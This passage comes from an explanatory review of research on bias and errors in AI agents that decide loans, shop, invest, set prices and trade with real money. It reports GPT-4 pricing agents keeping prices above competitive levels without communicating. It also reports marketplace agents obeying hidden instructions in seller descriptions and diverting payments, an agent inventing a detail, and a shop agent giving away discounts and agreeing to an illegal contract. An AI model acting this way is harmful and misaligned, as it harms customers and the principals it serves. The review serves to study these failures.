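A more legalistic instruction, to comply with fair lending law, worked less well. It removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap. Compared with no instruction, it also raised rates for both groups, by about 18 basis points for white applicants and 7 for Black applicants.

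Cook and Kazinnik warn that anti-bias prompts may mask bias without removing it, though they didn't test one. They argue that race affects the models' internal calculations from early on, so a sentence in the prompt is unlikely to undo its effect. They did find that other instructions could change the racial gap. In a test where Mistral 7B was given only a credit score and the applicant's race, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more when told it was a white loan officer and 37 basis points less when told it was a Black one.

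Agarwal and colleagues tested the remedy with three instructions. In one, they asked the model for fair decisions that comply with the law. In another, they told it to ignore the neighbourhood data. In the last, they told it that it was a fair lending examiner and that using neighbourhood demographics would be illegal. The table gives the average gap in refusals, in percentage points, for two of these instructions.

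| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | near zero | 1.8 |

No instruction helped all four models. The general request for fairness widened Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. It also made the stated reasons vaguer. Across all models and places, minority areas got the reason "Other" significantly more often in 35 of 60 comparisons, up from 20.

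These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bowen and colleagues tested one large commercial model with race stated in plain words, while Agarwal and colleagues tested four small models with a neighbourhood statistic. A model may disregard a line reading "Race: Black" more easily than a figure that looks like ordinary information about a property. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama still had a gap of 5.6 points under an instruction that explicitly named the neighbourhood data. The small models may also have followed the instructions badly, especially as Agarwal and colleagues used a different prompt format from the one the models were trained on.

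In both experiments, a lender could do better by deleting the line that gives race or neighbourhood data, since the two versions of the prompt would then be identical and the gap would vanish. Instructions matter most for signals that are hard to remove, such as names scattered through bank statements. None of the lending experiments tested whether an instruction removes a gap caused by names. Evidence from hiring is discouraging. According to Morla and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias prompts worked in simplified tests but stopped working once the prompts included realistic detail.

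### Racial information inside the model

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each turning one long list of numbers into another. Cook and Kazinnik recorded these numbers for pairs of sentences about loan applicants, with each pair identical except for the words "Black" and "white". They extracted a common pattern, called a control vector, from the differences. This pattern captures how the model represents race. They then added or subtracted a small amount of it at each layer while the model was setting an interest rate.

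With full financial details and stated race, the average difference between paired rates fell from 14 to 3.9 basis points in Mistral 7B and from 32.4 to 9.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. It barely changed in Llama 3.1 8B, from 6.5 to 6.1. The average reduction across all models and tests was about a third. In every test, some paired applications still received different rates.

The remedy has drawbacks that a prompt doesn't have. It needs access to the model's internal numbers, which rules out most commercial models. Cook and Kazinnik also chose the strength of the adjustment by testing 21 values on the same applications they used for their reported results, so the adjustment may work less well on new applications. They adjusted only one group's applications at a time. A lender that copied the method would therefore need to know each applicant's race and treat applicants differently because of it, which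 could itself be disparate treatment.

Tripathy and Buckmann looked for racial information in models whose decisions were already equal across racial groups. In Gemma, the internal difference between applications with Black and white names grew from layer to layer, then shrank almost to nothing in the last one. To test whether this difference could affect a decision, they multiplied its average by up to 40 and added it back while the model processed an application. Adding 40 times the average difference in the middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approvals for applicants with white names into refusals.

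The effect was mostly in one direction, as pushing refused applicants with Black names towards the white pattern seldom got them approved. But in Qwen2.5 14B, decisions on Black names were the easiest to change. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method mostly made the output incoherent. As a check, the researchers repeated the test on Gemma using differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. This means the internal pattern seems to carry information about race, not just spelling.

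Gemma's decisions were equal in normal use, where nothing multiplies that pattern by 40, but the result means that this equality depends on the model continuing to suppress information it still contains. The researchers also showed that someone who wanted to discriminate could bring the gap back by altering the model or its instructions, without openly asking for bias. They recommend testing a model's internals as well as its decisions. At a minimum, a lender that changes its agent's instructions or retrains the model shouldn't rely on an old test.

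A model can also change without the lender doing anything. Bowen and colleagues repeated their main experiment on GPT-4 Turbo in July 2024, three months after the original run. The approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 percentage points and the interest rate gap from 35 to 44 basis points.

### Newer models and agents

Research on hiring suggests that newer models are less biased towards white candidates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on résumés. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points. Every model released from July 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, usually by about a percentage point or less.

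The loan experiments don't show such a clear trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo's approval gap fell sharply between its 2023 and 2024 versions, but GPT-4 Turbo had a much wider gap than the older GPT-4. Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from July 2024, appears in several of the studies, so it is possible to hold the model constant and see how much the task and the signal of race matter:

| Study | Decision | What differed | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
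|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Kazinnik | Mortgage rate | Stated race | Black applicants paid 5 basis points more |
| Cook and Kazinnik | Mortgage rate | University | Howard graduates paid 4 basis points more |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Mortgage approval | Name | No significant gap |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Mortgage approval | Neighbourhood | 12.0 points more refusals in minority areas |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Résumé screening | Candidate's race | 3.0 points in favour of Black candidates |

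The prompts differed too, so the table can't isolate the effect of the signal. Still, the same model's results range from favouring Black candidates to heavily penalising minority neighbourhoods. To interpret a claim that "this model showed no racial bias", a lender needs to know which task and signal the researchers tested.

Race can affect newer models' answers too. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that information about race and gender shifted GPT-4.1's answers more than those of the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. The average shift for GPT-4.1 was large enough to turn a 50% chance of a "yes" into 98%, though it would hardly matter if the model was already 99% sure. The study covered decisions in general, not loans in particular.

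Morla and colleagues came closest to testing agents on loans. They gave four models invented profiles in lending, hiring and medical triage, changing only the name to suggest one of six combinations of race and sex. The models either decided at once, reasoned first, simulated a debate between two reviewers, or could ask for more information. Results differed consistently between groups only in hiring, where the difference was small and white men's names came last. However, each test was a single call to the model and no tools were run, so a request for more information got no reply.

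That study also corrects an error that can make a fair model look biased. A researcher might compare the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups with the gap between two runs on the same file. The first gap tends to be larger even if the model is fair, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues found a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as substantial bias, although this effect accounted for nearly all of it.

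None of these loan experiments tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, or an agent that gathers its own documents and sends a binding offer. Bias could enter at more points with such an agent, for instance if it asked some applicants for more paperwork than others. Several agents working together may create further problems. Morla and colleagues cite a credit-scoring simulation by Madigan and colleagues in which a group of agents produced a bias that could not be attributed to any single agent.

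### How far the results apply to real lenders

Few lenders let a language model decide on loans on its own. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf model for mortgages, and Cook and Kazinnik describe their set-up as a worst case. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually predict default less well than established credit models from tabular data. A lender is more likely to have a language model read documents and pass what it finds to a conventional scoring model. Bias could enter through a summary that calls one applicant's income "irregular" and another's "varied", but these experiments measured only final decisions and the reasons given for them.

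The evidence is also narrow. All the loan experiments that found a gap used American mortgages, and most compared Black with white applicants. It is uncertain whether the same models would treat names such as Polish or Pakistani ones differently in British personal loan applications.

It is also unclear whether giving a model more information about applicants would reduce the effect of race. Cook and Kazinnik compared prompts that gave only a credit score and race with prompts that added income, debts and loan size. The added information cut Llama 3.1 8B's racial gap from 59 to 5 basis points but raised Llama 3.1 70B's from 13 to 32. Command R went from charging Black applicants 97 basis points less to charging them 23 more. Even the longer prompts contained only half a dozen facts, far fewer than an agent would find in a few months of bank statements.

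## Experiments in simulated shopping, investing and pricing

Bias in lending mostly harms applicants, but an agent that shops or invests badly usually harms the person or firm it acts for. Researchers measure choice bias by building a simulated shop or market, varying its details at random, and recording what the agent picks.

### A shop that reshuffles its shelves

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping site called ACES. Each page shows eight real products of one kind, such as office lamps or toothpastes, in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction to buy one product that would suit a typical person.

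Before each trial, the software shuffles the products. It multiplies every price by a random factor, which leaves about two thirds of prices between 74% and 135% of the original. It also varies ratings and review counts, and it puts a "Sponsored" label on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" label on another, and a low-stock warning on yet another. On a real site, better products may tend to appear near the top, but here the order is random, so if a product sells better in the top row, the row is the cause.

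The researchers ran nearly 4,000 trials for each of three models and estimated the weight each model gave each feature. A feature with weight β multiplies a product's odds of selection by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label had a weight of 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. For example, the label would raise a product's chance of selection from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 24%.

The table also gives the price change that would offset each change to a listing, calculated from the weights. For example, if the weight on the logarithm of price is −1.62, a seller who gains the label could multiply the price by e^(1.06/1.62), or about 1.92, and sell as often as before.

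| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Add "Overall Pick" | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Double the number of reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Add "Sponsored" | −8% | −14% | −11% |

Claude Sonnet 4 is about as likely to choose a lamp at $42.50 in the top row as the same lamp at $20 in the row below. Few of the random price changes were that large, so the exact figure is an extrapolation. No single position is best. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner and about five times as often in the middle of the top row, but only half that increase appeared in the top left corner.

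Most of these trials have no right answer. Nobody knows which of eight different lamps suits a typical person, and a high rating is a sensible reason to buy. To find clear mistakes, Allouah and colleagues showed the agents eight listings that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper one in 26% of trials, GPT-4.1 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. Some agents identified the better listing but dismissed the difference as a "display error" or a temporary discount.

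Missing a 1% discount costs a shopper very little, and the newer models seldom missed one. In the December 2025 revision of their study, Allouah and colleagues report that agents have improved on simple tasks but still show strong position biases, which vary between providers and versions. A poster on the study, featuring Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, describes the same pattern.

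Telling the agent to ignore position made no measurable difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened the top-row effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replacing the screenshot with a plain text list didn't remove the bias either. Telling the agent to prioritise price seemed to help shoppers more. Without this instruction, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of being chosen by about 20%. With it, the same cut raised them by 81% to 165%, depending on the model, though some position bias remained.

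### Concentrated demand, model updates and reworded titles

In another test, Allouah and colleagues changed only the order of the products, over 1,000 trials per category. The agents often bought the same few products and never bought some of the others, and the most frequently bought products differed between models. An individual shopper may be satisfied with one of these products, but if a large share of shoppers used the same model, a seller's income would depend heavily on which products that model tended to buy.

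These preferences can change when a model is updated. While the researchers were writing, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. With the same products at the same prices, a Fitbit watch and a Kenmore washing machine each lost about 25 percentage points of market share, and the bestselling lamp and toilet paper changed. The preview version was slightly less likely to pick products in the top row, while the final version was more likely to pick them. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, tested in August 2025 and again in September, showed no significant change. As with GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage decisions, test results from before an update are a poor guide to how the model behaves afterwards.

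Sellers can also exploit an agent's habits. The researchers gave a second AI agent the details of one product in each category and the sales of its rivals, then asked it to write a more appealing title without inventing features. They repeated the 200 shuffled trials with the new title. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 did the shopping, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

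Results varied widely around those averages. The new title made no significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of category and model, but the rest included some very large gains. For a leather desk pad, the new title added "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" towards the front. The pad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4, and a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pad itself did not change, and its extra sales came from competitors that GPT-4.1 had previously chosen instead.

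### What a sales phrase is worth

Sales phrases that sway AI agents about equally often can differ widely in how much they lead the agents to overpay. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) presented agents with two products matched on price, rating and specifications, and added a sales phrase to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps until the agent chose it only half the time. At equal prices, each of six phrases led agents to choose the product at least 95% of the time, but the price increase needed to offset the phrase ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $2.40 to about $32 on $150 headphones.

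Not every such premium is a mistake, since "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" might be useful information if it is true. But the researchers also compared "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which state the same fact. The positive wording still produced one of the largest premiums, which is clear evidence of choice bias.

A balanced test can also conceal position bias. Suppose an agent always takes the first option. If the researchers put each product first half the time, the agent picks each product half the time and appears to have no preference. Buecheler and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's answers depended largely on position, and they left that model out of their comparisons between models.

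Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, varied prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages, and found large, predictable shifts in what agents chose. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) let agents search the web and found that they favoured items from certain sources over other items that met the request equally well.

The severity of position bias may depend on how long the agent reasons. ACES left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because they are slower. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions, run with five models at different levels of reasoning effort, with records of human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people. They also inspected lower-ranked listings less often than higher-ranked ones, but the effect was weaker than in humans.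 Position affected the agents' final choice mainly at low reasoning effort. The large effects in ACES may therefore apply best to fast, cheap agents. Using an agent to shop could even reduce the influence of rankings, if the provider pays for enough reasoning.

### A marketplace where the first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, put agents on both sides of a simulated market, whereas the sellers in ACES are only text on a page. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or building contractors, asks questions and pays. Each business has an agent that answers messages and makes offers. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

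A customer might ask for empanadas and free parking. If the business provides everything the customer asked for, the customer gains the value of the order minus the price. The value is set at twice the average price of the items. If anything is missing, the order is worth nothing. For items that cost $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 for a suitable meal gains $22, but loses $18 if the restaurant has no parking.

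When several offers arrived, every model favoured the first, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepting the third. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme, choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer.

Taking the first offer saves time and is harmless if all the offers are equally good, but it costs the customer money if a better one is still on its way. It also gives businesses the wrong incentive, since replying a second sooner wins more orders than cooking better food or charging less.

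The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, wherever they appeared in the list. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top row in ACES, but there the agent buys straight from the page. In Magentic Marketplace it uses the list only to decide whom to contact, and buys after a conversation. The order in which offers arrive may therefore have the effect that the order on the page has in ACES.

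When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a long list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may arrive first. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

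Some businesses in the simulation lied about awards or hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to both. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. A customer uses only one agent, so their risk depends on which model it runs on. Averaging over all models would hide this difference and make the market look moderately safe.

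### Investment preferences that models bring with them

An investing agent can favour some companies before it reads anything about them. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 427 large American companies. For each company, they wrote as many arguments for buying as for selling, with a predicted rise of 5% in every buy argument and a predicted fall of 5% in every sell argument. The model had to choose "buy" or "sell" ten times per company, with the arguments in a different order each time. Since the arguments balance, a consistent answer must come from what the model already associates with the company.

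Each company's score is the absolute difference between the number of "buy" and "sell" answers, divided by ten. Eight buys and two sells give 0.6, and so do two buys and eight sells. A model that answered at random would average about 0.25, because ten coin tosses usually do not split evenly.

Llama 4 Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96 in every sector, so its decisions were largely fixed in advance. GPT-4.1 averaged between 0.34 and 0.48, which is not far above chance. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, while GPT-4.1's scores for the two groups were nearly the same (0.43 and 0.40). Lee and colleagues describe this as a preference for large companies and attribute it to the greater amount of training text about them. However, the score shows only that most models leaned more strongly one way or the other on large companies.

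The evidence on sectors is weaker. The researchers compared each model's highest-scoring sector with its lowest, and among eleven sectors the two extremes will differ by chance. Llama 4 Scout's gap between energy and everyday consumer goods is hard to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of about the same size, but these have weaker statistical support and may be noise. Most models favoured contrarian arguments (for betting against the recent price trend) over momentum arguments (for following it). These models also often stuck to their first view when the researchers strengthened the evidence against it.

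*Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, also measured the direction of bias, scoring five open models from −1 (always sell) to +1 (always buy). Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Scout leaned most strongly towards buying. The researchers then found a single internal value in each model that they could raise or lower until "buy" and "sell" came out equally often. This adjustment changed 30% of Qwen's decisions and 33% of Llama's on the same evidence. It kept working as the model's input grew longer, while a written instruction to adopt a given stance lost its effect. The adjustment requires access to the model's internals and corrects only the overall tendency to buy or sell, so a model that scores zero could still favour one sector over another.

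### Copying the analysts

Investing agents also read financial writing, which tends to be optimistic. For *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 reports by stock analysts. The analysts rated 72% of the companies "bullish", meaning that they expected the share to do well, and only 26 companies "bearish". The researchers also classified the companies by their shares' later returns, with 30% bullish, 30% bearish and 40% in between.

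To test whether models correct for this optimism, Hu and Zhao deleted the opening sentence of each report, which states the analyst's rating, and asked the model for its own. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87% of the time without the sentence and 95% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4, agreement rose from 80% to 91%. One sentence in a report of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) therefore influenced the models' decisions. Agreement without the sentence is harder to interpret, because the rest of the report argues the analyst's case, and a model that always answered "bullish" would agree with 72% of the ratings. Replacing the real rating with a false one also swayed the models, sometimes including GPT-5.

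When models could see the analysts' rating, their predictions matched later returns about 33% of the time, almost the same as the analysts'. Assigning ratings at random in the same proportions as the analysts would have done as well (0.72 × 30% + 0.27 × 40%, or about 33%), and answering "neutral" every time would have done better, at 40%. Without the rating, some models beat the analysts and others did worse. Removing strongly opinionated sentences from the report improved accuracy by two to four points, mainly for small models. Without such editing, models mostly repeat the optimism in the text, so an agent that reads analysts' reports for its principal doesn't provide an independent check on them.

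### Why combining models doesn't remove a shared error

Combining several models' answers is a safeguard that can cancel out their individual errors, but not an error they all share. Suppose a share is worth $100 and three models estimate its value at $109, $105 and $104. Each estimate includes a shared error of +$6, perhaps because all three models learned from the same enthusiastic articles, and the models' individual errors are +$3, −$1 and −$2. The individual errors cancel out in the average of $106, but the shared error remains $6. Averaging the estimates of 300 models with the same shared error wouldn't reduce it either.

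Majority votes have the same weakness. If three models are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, derives the majority's accuracy when errors are correlated:

M = p(p + ρ(1 − p))(3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)) / (1 + ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of each model, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). When p is 60%, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the accuracy of a three-model majority vote from 64.8% to 60.8%. When ρ is 1, the majority's accuracy is 60%, the same as a single model's.

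Zhang then measured the correlation in practice. From February to November 2026, a trading system separately queried Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for daily calls on 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology. There were 189 cases in which all three gave a buy or sell call on the same stock on the same day. At least 95% of these were unanimous buys, both in calm markets and after a fall. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96. By a standard formula, 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation, the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority call was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent models of the same accuracy.

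The models are less alike than this high correlation suggests. If all three recommend buying nearly every time, they will be right or wrong together whatever their reasoning. The 189 cases also exclude every day on which any model recommended holding the stock, which removes the milder disagreements. When all recommendations are counted, 27.5% of DeepSeek's were to sell, compared with only 1.8% of Claude's. The sample is also small, comes from one market and includes only one major sell-off.

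The three models come from different companies, but using several suppliers didn't make their answers independent. Zhang cites a study of more than 300 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that errors were substantially correlated even between providers, and most correlated among the larger and more accurate models. This is broadly what the component sharing hypothesis predicts if common training data is the cause. The danger is that an investor will treat agreement among the models as a reason for confidence and place a bigger bet.

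Combining models helps with errors they don't share. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models summarise companies' quarterly filings, then asked a second model whether the outlook was good or bad. With one model's summary, the answer differed from the answer based on the full filing in 31.5% of cases. Merging in another model's summary reduced that to 25.6%. Reading the full filing twice changed the answer 7% of the time, so merging removed only about a quarter of the additional changes caused by summarising. A single summary had kept the headline results but dropped much of the context needed to interpret them. Asking one model to keep the caveats and comparisons worked better than merging, reducing the rate to 21.2%.

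### High prices without an agreement

Pricing agents can harm shoppers while profiting the sellers they work for. Suppose two shops sell the same mug, which costs each of them £4. A hundred customers a day will pay up to £10 and always buy from the cheaper shop. Competition should push the price down to about £4. If both shops charge £10, each sells 50 mugs and makes £300 profit a day. A shop that cuts its price to £9.99 makes £599 a day, but only until its rival responds. If the rival then drops to £4 and stays there, the first shop has gained £299 once and forgoes £300 on every later day. A patient seller therefore keeps its price at £10, even if the two shops never communicate.

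Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first posted in 2024, tested whether language models would collude on prices. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for later rounds. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions were to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level.

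The wording of the instructions affected prices. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the researchers told the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. The researchers also analysed the agents' written plans and found that concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices. A shop owner could easily give such instructions without intending to fix prices.

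The experiment is now old. It also used two identical agents that watched each other for hundreds of rounds, which is almost ideal for keeping prices high. More sellers should make high prices harder to maintain. With six shops charging £10 for the mug, each earns only £100 a day, so a shop that undercuts the others gains £499 at once, and it takes five days of lost profit to cancel out that gain. New sellers, or competitors with different software, could also stop prices from staying high.

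Choice bias in buyers' agents could weaken price competition too. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which AI agents do the buying. It assumes that the best position multiplies a product's odds of selection by about 3.7, while differences in price and quality together raise them by at most about 16%, so a seller gains far more from a better position than from a lower price. But in ACES, a 10% price cut alone raised the odds by about 20%. The simulation therefore probably understates the effect of price, at least for the models in ACES.

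### Real stakes, real sellers and users who notice

In most of these experiments, nobody receives or uses the product the model chooses. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that a model's choice of product doesn't measure what a person gains from it. It cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 real participants, in which an AI that actively promoted sponsored e-books got many more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did. Yet the participants it had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep the book when offered a dollar instead. Steering a choice doesn't always leave the buyer worse off, and a simulation without buyers can't show whether it did.

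Simulated buyers and sellers also don't adapt to each other over time. In ACES, one seller rewrote a single title once, while its seven competitors left theirs unchanged. If all eight kept rewriting, the gains might cancel out or grow. Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment on real search assistants, in which sellers added text to their pages to make the assistants promote their products. As more sellers did so, the assistants recommended all the products less often. The agents in Magentic Marketplace don't learn from earlier rounds either, so a restaurant that disappoints its customers doesn't lose its reputation.

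Real users may complain, return the goods, change the instructions or switch to another agent. Those reactions limit the loss and determine how long it goes undetected, a delay that none of these simulations measures. A shopper would notice the same evening that a restaurant had no parking, but might never find out that a lamp in the bottom row cost half as much as the one the agent bought. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* announcement defends simulation because real deployments can't answer such questions safely. Small trials with real money, including some in which agents bargain over actual goods, carry more risk but let people react. Records of real markets can show whether automated pricing has made customers pay more.

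## Trials in which agents handled real money

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Each agent had $100 to spend and could make deals without anyone's approval. The employees then met to hand over the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the agents performed and whether the employees were satisfied.

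### One set of goods, four markets

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and their preferred bargaining style. The answers became their agent's instructions. Software on the office messaging system then picked agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants didn't know about this difference, and they learned which market counted only after filling in a survey. The market that counted was one of the two all-Opus ones. More than 500 items were listed there, and the agents made 186 deals worth just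 over $4,000 in total.

Participants got their models at random, so the mixed markets work like a matched-pair test of the agents. Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

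One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus acted for the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku offered the same ruby at $40 and lowered the price to $35.

On raw averages, Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is larger than the adjusted estimates, but the two averages don't cover the same items. The adjusted estimates are more reliable, though they include only items that sold, and Anthropic notes that they could be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals.

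Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference. Participants who asked for this sold their items for about $6 more, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay less. Anthropic points out that this contrasts with a study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts do affect how well their agents perform.

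Some agents also bought things their principals probably would not have approved. One participant's agent bought them the same model of snowboard they already owned. Another agent was arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its principal's dog, and the colleague's agent made up a detail about moving into a new home.

### A loss that nobody notices

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Ratings at opposite ends of this scale can cancel out in an average, but satisfaction ratings also barely differed between the two models.

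Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what each model had bought and sold for them, without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If users had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a third of the time. But 28 people are too few to show that users can't tell the difference. Even if 70% of all users preferred the stronger model's results, a sample of that size would produce a statistically significant majority only about half the time.

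Participants had a better chance than ordinary customers of noticing that a weaker model had got them worse deals, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets. A customer with only one agent would see the bike sell for $38 and never learn that it could have sold for $65. The average participant made about five deals in the real market. At roughly $2.50 a deal, the weaker model would cost that person about $14, not counting the deals it failed to make.

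Firms often discover errors through customer complaints, but a customer who thinks a poor deal was fair has no reason to complain. The error could therefore go undetected for as long as they use the agent. Checking the agent's log wouldn't help much, because every step in selling a bike for $38 may look reasonable. The loss shows up only when somebody gives the same task to another agent, as Anthropic did.

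If stronger models cost more, people with less money could do worse in every negotiation. The price advantage is a transfer from one side to the other, so it would disappear if both sides had equally good agents. Project Deal assigned the models at random, so it can't show who would end up with which. It was also a small pilot whose volunteers worked for an AI company, traded with colleagues and had little at stake, and people may examine a $12 deal less closely than a $12,000 one. Both models came from Anthropic. Nobody lost money to a stronger model, because the deals in the mixed markets were never carried out. The price gap is more credible than the survey result, partly because Zhu and colleagues, whom Anthropic cites, had similar findings on model size.

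### A shop run by an agent

Earlier in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the agent's instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking popular products, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

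The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that when employees started asking for tungsten cubes, the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. Buying a large batch of them caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time, the agent told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15.

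Customers talked the agent into discounts and free goods. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced a plan to end discount codes, but resumed offering them within days. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made the agent too willing to grant requests. Customers who benefit from a mistake have little reason to report it, so a shop can't rely on them to catch prices that are too low.

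Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 in the second phase. The agent could now see what each item had cost at all times and collect payment before placing an order. New instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. It quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. By December 2025, the business had expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses had become rare.

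Anthropic considers the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. But no comparison shop ran without these procedures, so their effect can't be separated from that of the newer models or better tools. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. The agent set prices without supervision, but it still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, was a weaker safeguard. After Anthropic introduced it, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up the full price of an item each time. The chief executive refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots, which also makes votes among similar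 models unreliable.

The improved shop was still easy to exploit. An engineer proposed a contract fixing the January price of 400 pounds of onions at $260, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The agent also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

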